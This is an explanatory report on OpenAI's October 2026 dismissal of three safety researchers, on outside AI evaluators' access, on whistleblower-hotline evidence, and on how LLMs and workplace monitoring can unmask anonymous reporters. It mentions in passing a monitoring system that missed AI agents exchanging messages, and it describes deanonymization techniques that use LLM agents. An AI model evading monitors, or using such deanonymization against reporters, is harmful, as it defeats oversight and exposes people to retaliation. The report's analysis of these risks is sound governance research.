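The three gave their side on 8 October by publishing a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which oversee or advise on safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work and answered the allegations they had heard. They added details in posts on X.

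Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's intentions by reading its written reasoning. He had looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's recent Astra models, and he was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that Huo quotes, he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its internal policies for the investigation during it, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

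Balesni helped found Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, before he joined OpenAI. He also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable, which required long discussions with people outside OpenAI. He says that board members and senior executives knew about the work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

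Wang's case instead concerned an executive's email. She co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing" that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter later adopted. She says she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, and says she told the executive within minutes.

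In the letter, the three also respond to rumours. They deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and point out that the article damaged their own work on the subject. They had also heard an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

### What they asked OpenAI to do

The researchers made three recommendations, none of which was to reinstate them:

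- **Outside auditors:** OpenAI should keep Altman's promise of employee-like access, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR.
- **Monitorability:** As long as OpenAI relies on reading models' reasoning for safety, it should not go ahead with developments that make this harder.
- **Open discussion:** OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

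OpenAI said it agreed with all three. Agreeing to the first and third is easy because they are close to things it had already promised. The second could force the company to give up a more capable design, and its record on this is mixed. Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor, and that the company released it two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models.

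### OpenAI's account

In a public reply on 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

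OpenAI told Huo that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If so, Korbak's explanation of his contact with METR would answer only part of the case against him. OpenAI also shared a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, before the researchers posted their letter. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote.

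Parts of the researchers' account are compatible with OpenAI's. Wang acknowledges opening an email that was not meant for her. Balesni acknowledges sharing materials after removing sensitive details, but OpenAI may have considered the remaining material sensitive too. OpenAI also has ordinary reasons not to publish its evidence, including the privacy of former staff, the risk of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information.

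None of those reasons would prevent OpenAI from giving the details to the people it dismissed. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three in the same week and gave the handling of information as its reason. OpenAI has not publicly contested that Korbak's job included talking to METR. Only OpenAI, and in some cases METR, can see the records needed to settle most other points.

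| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they break clear rules? | Yes, more than once | No. Some rules were still being written, and they followed existing norms | The policies in force at the time |
| Did Korbak tell METR too much? | No public details | Talking to METR was his job | His messages and instructions |
| Did Balesni share confidential information? | No public details | No. He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | The documents and his managers' replies |
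| Did Wang misuse her access to an executive's email? | No public details | No. She opened one message by accident and reported it | Email logs and her requests to IT |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | A breach of trust | They put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests | Internal discussion of the decision |

An impartial investigator could resolve the first four questions fairly quickly. If Wang asked IT to remove her access, for example, there should be a record of the request. The last question is harder, because an employer can dismiss someone for a real violation that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. To test for that, the investigator would have to find out how OpenAI treated other people who made similar mistakes.

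No such inquiry is public so far. OpenAI's public replies came from the company and the research leader, and none came from the three bodies that received the letter. METR, which could compare Korbak's account with the messages it received, declined to comment to Huo. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Nolan describes these as inquiries into cybersecurity and safety practices. By late November, there was no public sign that any of the three researchers had sued. A lawsuit could give them access to OpenAI's records, though a private settlement might keep those records from the public.

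### How the Raising Concerns Policy applies

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy protects people who raise a concern with the company or report to a public authority. The company's summary of the policy lists the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the SEC and the California Attorney General's Office as agencies that staff may contact, and the full text adds legislators. Talking to METR is neither raising a concern with the company nor reporting to a public authority. METR is a private nonprofit with no power to enforce laws, and OpenAI invites it in on terms that OpenAI negotiates.

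The same policy treats mishandling restricted data and opening unauthorised communication channels as misconduct. A colleague who thought Korbak had told METR too much could therefore have reported him through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI would have formally investigated the report under its stricter procedure.

Most employees can avoid breaking confidentiality rules by not discussing their work with outsiders, but a researcher assigned to help an outside evaluator has to discuss it. If METR asks why OpenAI's monitoring system missed a group of agents exchanging messages, a full answer may require describing how the system works, which could be a trade secret that OpenAI forbids staff to reveal. A manager may later decide that the full answer went too far, but a vague one may lead METR to the wrong conclusion about a dangerous incident. Managers' instructions, confidentiality terms and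 habit determine what the researcher is allowed to say, and some of those rules apparently did not exist yet during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation may not protect a researcher who answers METR's questions. It covers people who raised a concern, and answering questions may not count as raising one, even if the answers embarrass the company. If OpenAI then dismisses the researcher for mishandling information, the policy describes no way to appeal, as AIWI noted in January.

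The law has a similar gap. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California protects whistleblowers who report inside the company or go to the government, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on the dismissals.

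A good argument for that view is that if the law protected disclosures to any private safety group, an employee could send a company's most sensitive designs to an organisation that had poor security or was controlled by a competitor. The argument is weaker for an evaluator the company has chosen. OpenAI already sets confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, so it has some control over what happens to the information. A narrower rule could protect honest answers to an appointed evaluator's questions, provided the answers stayed within the agreed subject of the investigation.

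Even without protection for talking to METR, a covered employee could still sue under SB 53 if an earlier protected report had contributed to their dismissal. The three worked on safety and might well count as covered employees. But they did not identify a specific report of that kind in their letter, which is mostly about the ordinary work of safety research.

### New rules for outside evaluators

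On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for employee discussions, disputes and conflicts of interest. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. They had also feared that outside auditors would get much more limited access, which was closer to what happened.

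Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people work at OpenAI for four months and Apollo has the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

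The rules on talking to staff are the most relevant to the October dispute. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

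This is an improvement for approved employees, who now know that they may talk to the assessors. It partly answers the letter's request for clear rules, although approval alone doesn't tell them how much they may reveal. Employees who are not on the list are worse off. For example, an engineer cannot tell Apollo that a test was misleading without OpenAI finding out that they made contact.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

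Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to work with them. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The dismissed researchers lacked this safeguard, and OpenAI's published policy gives its staff no comparable right.

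### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute that year. In January, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The Wall Street Journal identified the product in a headline as an "adult mode". OpenAI denied that the dismissal was connected to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

The two cases require different evidence. OpenAI accused the executive of something unrelated to her safety concerns, so an investigator could examine the discrimination complaint separately, including who made it and when. In October, the alleged misconduct involved the safety work itself, at least for Korbak and Balesni. The violations OpenAI has in mind may be conversations that the researchers regard as their job.

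In both cases, a short interval between a concern and a dismissal justifies a closer look but does not prove retaliation. People who work on safety raise concerns often, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will come soon after one. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove the January case was retaliation, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions from that.

A dispute from 2024 is closer to the October 2026 case, because both were about whether OpenAI could punish conduct that staff considered normal. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said the company had searched his communications and had also objected to his conversations with outsiders, including people at a think tank, about the future of AI policy. He said such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues reportedly agreed. Mowshowitz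 concluded in *OpenAI #8* that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete.

### Why a disputed dismissal deters colleagues

The researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses and had left the company by the time they wrote this, but their dismissal could plausibly have had that effect whether or not they were innocent.

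OpenAI has not described what Korbak did, so a researcher still at OpenAI who talks to METR every week can't tell whether those conversations are safe. They are clearly risky if Korbak did nothing wrong, but may be perfectly safe if he revealed something that he should obviously have kept secret. The researcher might lose a job and valuable equity by guessing wrong, so the cautious choice is to say less to METR, even about things that OpenAI would have been happy for METR to know.

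A vague rule is also most likely to deter careful employees who want to comply but don't know where the limit is. Evaluators depend on these employees to explain test results and point out what is missing. The rule is less likely to deter someone determined to leak a secret, who already knows that leaking is forbidden and has decided to take the risk.

OpenAI's memo may have reassured some staff. Even after the dismissals, people at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that they doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. But they spoke anonymously, so we can't infer much about whether colleagues felt able to object openly at work.

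OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without publishing anything about the three researchers. It could give staff examples of what they may tell an appointed evaluator, what needs approval and who can approve it, and promise not to punish anyone who follows written advice that later turns out to be wrong. It could also let a group outside management, such as the Safety and Security Committee, review the evidence before the company dismisses a safety researcher for sharing information. Colleagues would then know that someone other than the executives involved had checked the evidence, even without knowing the details themselves.

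## What is known about whether internal channels are used and work

No frontier AI developer publishes figures on how many concerns its staff report, or on what happens to those concerns and the people who report them. The best evidence comes from other industries, where academics and hotline vendors have studied millions of reports. Most of those reports are about workplace conduct, fraud or misused assets, so they tell us more about how people use a hotline than about how well a company would handle a warning about a dangerous model.

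### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University conducted the study of nearly two million reports that AIWI cites in its campaign. They used records from NAVEX, the vendor that AIWI identified as running Anthropic's hotline. NAVEX did not give them names or the text of individual reports. They compared three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports from employees, with the company's later lawsuits and settlements.

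The two professors summarised an early version, covering more than 900 public companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

| | Following year | Following three years |
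|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, added that companies with busier hotlines paid less in government fines, and estimated that even a modest increase in reporting could save up to $8 million. The two accounts differ on whether busy hotlines reduce reports to regulators. In 2018 the professors found no link, but Welch later wrote that companies with busier hotlines had fewer complaints to the federal workplace safety agency.

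These results are good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a bad sign. If the number of reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits, but they faced fewer.

These results don't show that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. Companies that used their systems actively were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used theirs less. A well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Welch describes active use partly as reviewing reports more often, so the study may be measuring managers' attentiveness as much as employees' willingness to report. A stronger test would be to promote the hotline at randomly chosen companies and compare them with the rest.

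Other evidence concerns how companies discover wrongdoing. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells compliance software. In that survey, a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct traced over 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* cites a 2024 global study in which tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases, three times as many as internal audits did. Both figures leave out undiscovered misconduct, so they can't measure how much the channels missed.

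### How often reports are anonymous, and how often they hold up

The most detailed recent figures come from a vendor, NAVEX, whose *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. It includes only organisations that received at least ten reports, so it leaves out those whose channels were barely used. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees.

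In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another vendor, reports a similar figure of 56%, but that is a share of all its cases, not a median across organisations. Weighting NAVEX's anonymity rate for each type of report by how common that type is gives only about 28% of all reports. This is lower than the median because the largest organisations, which receive many of the reports, tend to have less anonymous reporting. Many organisations also log conversations and emails, which are almost never anonymous. In the median organisation, 71% of web-form reports were anonymous.

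In the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if it proves at least partly correct, and excludes cases closed for lack of information from the calculation. Anonymous reports are probably more likely to be closed for that reason, so the real difference in how often reports lead to a finding may be larger.

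Some of the gap probably reflects the kinds of complaint people make anonymously, so it does not mean that anonymous reporters are less honest. Reporters withheld their names in 43% of reports about incivility at work but only 8% of reports about data privacy. Investigators confirmed 48% of the incivility reports and 74% of the privacy reports.

Another part may come from unanswered questions. In the median organisation, anonymous reporters returned to the hotline after 31% of reports, the highest rate in five years. An investigator who needs more detail from an anonymous engineer will therefore often not get it.

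The median case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. At that pace, a report filed a week before a model's release would still be open on the release date.

Welch found that companies were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports, which are based on what someone heard from others, than first-hand ones. Compliance officers told him that second-hand reporters often check a story before passing it on, while first-hand reports are more often frivolous or personal. They added that people with valid first-hand complaints may stay silent out of fear. A report from an engineer who only heard from a colleague that a team skipped a test may therefore still be useful.

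In the NAVEX data, companies substantiated 16% of the retaliation complaints they decided, compared with 44% for reports of all kinds in the median organisation. Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on a manager's motive. Companies also have a reason not to confirm these complaints, since doing so means admitting they broke their promise not to retaliate. The data can't separate these explanations. Retaliation complaints made up 1.2% of all reports, but NAVEX warns that a low number does not necessarily mean a low risk. Someone who has just suffered for using a hotline may not want to use it again.

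### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Hotline data shows little about what happens to people who report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines that question using 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. Beri and Baker researched each case in interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

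Beri and Baker give a range where they could not establish a fact in every case. They treat the unknown cases as "no" for the lower figure and "yes" for the higher one.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker also looked at other people's accounts and at what each person stood to gain.

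Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had reported outside it. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases, most often through harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Both had leaked government secrets to outside publishers, so their cases are weak evidence about how safe a company hotline is.

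The way Beri and Baker chose their cases limits what the percentages mean. A list of famous whistleblowers leaves out people whose managers fixed the problem quickly and people who stayed anonymous. The sample therefore probably overstates how often people go outside the organisation, and Beri and Baker say that it understates anonymity. It may also overstate retaliation, because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy. The study is more useful for showing how cases that become public tend to develop. The insider often raises the concern within the organisation first and goes outside it when that fails.

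### Where two popular figures come from

Campaigners often say that people who reported internally make up more than 90% of retaliation cases. The figure comes from a working paper that the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto announced in *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). The firm represents whistleblowers and employs the paper's authors. Kohn, Petit and colleagues describe their counting method in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*.

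A review of published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts found 102 in which it was clear how the person had reported. The person had suffered retaliation solely for reporting internally in 91% of these, solely for going to the government in 5%, and for both in 4%. The retaliation was ruled illegal in 19 cases, 18 of which involved internal reports alone.

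Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation, but they have no count of the people who reported and faced no retaliation. Suppose 900 employees report only to their company and 100 go to the government, and employers retaliate against one in ten of each group. Internal reporters would then make up 90% of the retaliation cases, even though both routes were equally risky.

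That example may be close to reality. *Report Proves that Qui Tam Statutes Have "No Negative Impact" on Compliance Programs* (Orr, 2010) describes a National Whistleblower Center study of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Nearly 90% of the whistleblowers in those lawsuits had first reported internally. This is only a rough comparison, because the two samples cover different laws and many people in the second later reported externally.

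Internal reporting may still be riskier. An employer can punish someone for reporting only if it knows who they are, and a person who goes straight to the SEC can report anonymously. Testing this would require following people who report internally and people who report externally from their first report, including those who never go to court.

According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter internally. The share was about 85% in the 2019 report, according to the National Law Review. The 2015 figure, about 80%, also included people who had not reported internally but knew that the company was already aware of the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*. Crowell & Moring adds that nearly half of the recipients were current or former employees, so the 80% probably applies only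 to those employees.

Award recipients are also a tiny minority of the people who contact the SEC. In the 2024 financial year the agency received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. The following year it received about 27,000 tips and gave awards to 48 people, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. Many awards relate to tips from earlier years, so these figures give only a rough success rate, but it is well below 1%.

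The figure still supports AIWI's point that many successful whistleblowers reported to their employer first, but it does not show how often internal reporting works.

### What AI staff have said

The only evidence specific to AI companies comes from AIWI, which interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that a "large share" of its interviewees did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. AIWI does not say how many people took part, how it found them or which companies they worked for.

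It describes some staff who suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that would make their working life harder. One survey respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on retaliation does little to reassure someone with that fear, because an employee who stops getting invited to meetings may never be able to prove why.

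People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are more likely than their colleagues to have a concern or a bad experience, so distrust of the channel may be less common among staff in general. This selection is less likely to explain the lack of awareness, because people interested in whistleblowing should, if anything, know more about their company's procedure than others do. The Anthropic employee who described that company's hotline in 2024 trusted management but still had to look up the name of the link.

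Beri and Baker found similar worries in their older cases. Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged people in at least 40% of them, and fear of retaliation did in at least 43%. These people went ahead anyway, but the same worries have presumably stopped others, who don't appear in any of this data.

### How far the evidence applies to technical risk

The findings on fear and trust probably carry over best to AI developers, because they depend more on the workplace than on the subject of the report. Beri and Baker expect the personal sacrifice to be especially great in AI, where a whistleblower may give up a lucrative career in a small, close-knit industry.

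The substantiation rates in the NAVEX data apply to AI developers only for concerns that an investigator can settle from records, such as a skipped evaluation. The closest category is product quality and safety, where companies substantiated 69% of reports and 18% were anonymous. For discrimination, which depends much more on judgement and motive, they substantiated 32% of reports and 40% were anonymous. A report that a safeguard is missing might therefore be fairly likely to be substantiated, but one can't infer from these rates how a company would treat a prediction that a model will be uncontrollable.

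The link with lawsuits is the hardest to apply to AI developers. Stubben and Welch suggest that a hotline helps by telling managers about a problem early enough to deal with it. This fits theft or harassment that managers have not noticed. In many disputes over AI risk, however, leaders have already seen the test results and disagree about what they mean, so another report adds little information. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a company could release dangerous models for three years without being sued over them and still cause a disaster later.

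### Figures a developer could publish

Publishing this kind of data is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Transparency International's *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* is a framework for collecting and reporting such data.

AI developers would have to take more care because they are likely to receive few reports about safety. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 reports a year on all subjects. Product quality and safety accounts for 0.69% of reports across all organisations, or less than one of those 80. An AI developer would probably receive more safety reports than that, since safety is a larger part of its work, but perhaps only a handful. If it announced that it had received one anonymous report about biological weapons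 testing in the spring, colleagues could start guessing who sent it.

The company could reduce that risk by publishing once a year, using broad categories and combining several years when a number is very low. These figures would be the most informative:

| Figure | What readers could learn | How to protect reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff, with safety concerns counted separately | Whether staff use the channel for safety at all | Give a range if there are fewer than about ten |
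| Share of reports that are anonymous | Whether trust is rising or falling over several years | One figure for the whole company |
| Median time to a first reply and to an answer | Whether reports sit unread | No dates for individual cases |
| Share of safety concerns answered before the release they were about | Whether the process is fast enough to matter | Do not name the models |
| Outcomes, including cases closed for lack of information | Whether reports ever change anything | Do not break outcomes down by team |
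| Share of named reporters who left within a year, compared with other staff | Whether quiet retaliation may be happening | Combine several years |

A developer could track how many safety concerns led to a change, how many it answered without making one, and how many it sent to the board. Whether a concern was substantiated should not be the main outcome. The channel has still served an engineer well if they were wrong about a risk but got a careful answer, yet that case would count as a failure in a substantiation rate.

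When numbers are too small to publish in any form, an outside auditor could read the underlying files and say publicly whether the company had handled them properly. Anthropic already commissions a similar yearly review of whether it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Every figure in the table still depends on someone making a report. To learn about staff who had concerns but didn't report them, a developer would need to have an outside body survey all its staff, asking whether they know how to report, whether they would trust the process, and whether they kept a serious safety concern to themselves in the past year. The answers to the last question would probably be the most useful, and the company could publish them as a single percentage without exposing anyone.

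## Whether an anonymous report stays anonymous in a monitored workplace

Anthropic tells its staff that it "cannot unmask" anyone who reports anonymously through its hotline. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports to its hotline, the Integrity Line. Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as the time it was sent and the sender's internet address. Both statements may be true, but either company might still be able to work out who sent a report by using the report's content and the many other records the company keeps.

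### What the promises cover

Anthropic guarantees anonymity only when staff use its hotline tool to report concerns about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The guarantee does not cover an engineer who emails the same concern or reports a different kind of problem.

OpenAI's promise covers what OpenAI itself can see, but not what the hotline's vendor records, how long the vendor keeps those records or what would happen if a court asked for them. Uploaded files could also identify the person reporting, because a document can contain its creator's name. The Integrity Line also accepts spoken reports, and OpenAI's policy does not specify whether its Compliance team hears the recording or reads a transcript. A colleague who heard the recording might recognise the voice.

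In late 2025, both companies told the Future of Life Institute that they protect anonymous reports with technical measures. The survey form gave an anonymous hotline and an encrypted system as examples. Such measures can stop a company from receiving the sender's name with the report, but they don't limit what it can infer from the text.

### Traces on work devices and document records

If an employee opens the hotline's website on a work laptop or the office network, the company may have a record of the visit. The record would not normally show what the employee wrote, but it would narrow the search for the sender if a report arrived a few minutes later.

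Looking up the rules can leave a trace too. The Anthropic employee who described that company's hotline in 2024 reached it through an internal short link. OpenAI's policy gives both an internal shortcut and the hotline's public address. People open such links out of curiosity or during training, so a single click is weak evidence that someone made a report, unless very few others clicked.

Records of who opened a document are usually more revealing. If a report quotes a test result that appears in only one file, everyone who opened that file becomes a possible author. An investigator may see their names without looking for them, because checking whether the team ran the test can mean reading the same logs.

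### What is known about monitoring at AI developers

The most specific public account of a search for leakers concerns OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises an article in The Information that relied on one unnamed person. After a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs, the security team reportedly enters the text into a version of ChatGPT that can read company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way is unclear.

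There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used this system on a hotline report. The method could work on one, though, and might work better than on a news story, because a report to Compliance is likely to contain more technical detail.

OpenAI has plenty of material to search. Palazzolo reports in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* that, according to former employees, everyone at the then 3,000-person company constantly discussed their work on Slack. OpenAI's policy treats using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so staff who discuss a worrying test will mostly do so where the company keeps a copy.

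According to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, the company also went through his messages. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed from its safety team in autumn 2026, said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. But she says she told the executive herself about the message she had opened, so her case isn't evidence that monitoring exposed her.

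Most of this evidence is about OpenAI, which has had more public disputes with its staff than other developers. Other companies may monitor just as much.

AI developers have strong reasons to keep detailed records. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model elsewhere and try to remove its safeguards, so the company needs to know who accessed the weights to notice a theft. It also needs records to find out who had a document that leaked. The records can also help someone who reports a concern, because a test log may be the best proof that a colleague skipped a required evaluation. To protect reporters, companies should therefore keep these logs but restrict who can search them and for what purpose.

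### Knowledge that only a few people have

A report's anonymity set is the group of people who could have sent it, given everything the reader knows. The set may start as the whole company, but each detail in the report can shrink it. Hundreds of people could have written a complaint that "testing is rushed", but a complaint about one evaluation's scoring method might have only five possible authors.

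Security measures can also shrink the group of people who could have written an anonymous report, by limiting who sees sensitive material. For example, Anthropic now guarantees the unredacted version of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, not to everyone with regular clearance. If an anonymous report complains that the public version leaves out something important, its author is probably one of the people with the full text.

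Reporters can also unintentionally reveal who they are through what they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from what they wrote about. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

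Those users had written many posts and had not tried to hide, so they were easier to identify than someone who files one careful report. A second test by Lermen and colleagues used text closer to a hotline report. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect their privacy. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Lermen and colleagues had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them. Earlier work had shown that agents could match project descriptions in these interviews to published papers. An employer could similarly match an engineer's description of a test to an internal document.

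A large workforce gives an anonymous reporter only limited protection. When Lermen and colleagues used a system to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, it found 68% of the correct matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. In both cases, 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

### Writing style

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage in April 2026 and asking who wrote it. Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. She got the same result on a friend's computer, so she considers it unlikely that Claude took her name from her account. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that another journalist successfully repeated the experiment with part of his 2019 book, though the model may have seen that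 book in training. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this ability on a much larger scale. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Given one review, with no web search and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time. Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so 49% of the time, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 5% of the time.

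These results are relevant to AI developers because the reviewers were machine learning researchers, like many of the developers' staff, and a review is a technical criticism of someone else's work, much like a safety concern. A model may also recognise a reviewer's expertise or favourite arguments, so the results don't measure style alone. Longer texts are probably easier to attribute. In a smaller set of private reviews, Fable 5.2 attributed 68% of ordinary reviews to the right person, but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write.

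The risk depends heavily on how much a person has published. For authors that Opus 5.5 rated as completely unknown to it, it correctly attributed fewer than 2% of texts. A well-known safety researcher is therefore much easier to identify this way than a security engineer with no public writing. An employer could also use a model's reported confidence to filter out weak guesses. When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

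An employer also has the advantage of a short list of suspects and a large collection of their writing. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied a similar situation using news articles and an older model, GPT-4.1. Their agent compared measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of words, before judging whether two texts had the same author. They scored the agent using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the target's articles the agent found with how often its matches were right.

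The agent scored 0.83 when it had one suspect and 500 earlier articles by that person, and 0.67 when it had only ten articles. With 500 articles for each suspect, its score fell to 0.60 when it had to choose among three suspects and to 0.36 among ten.

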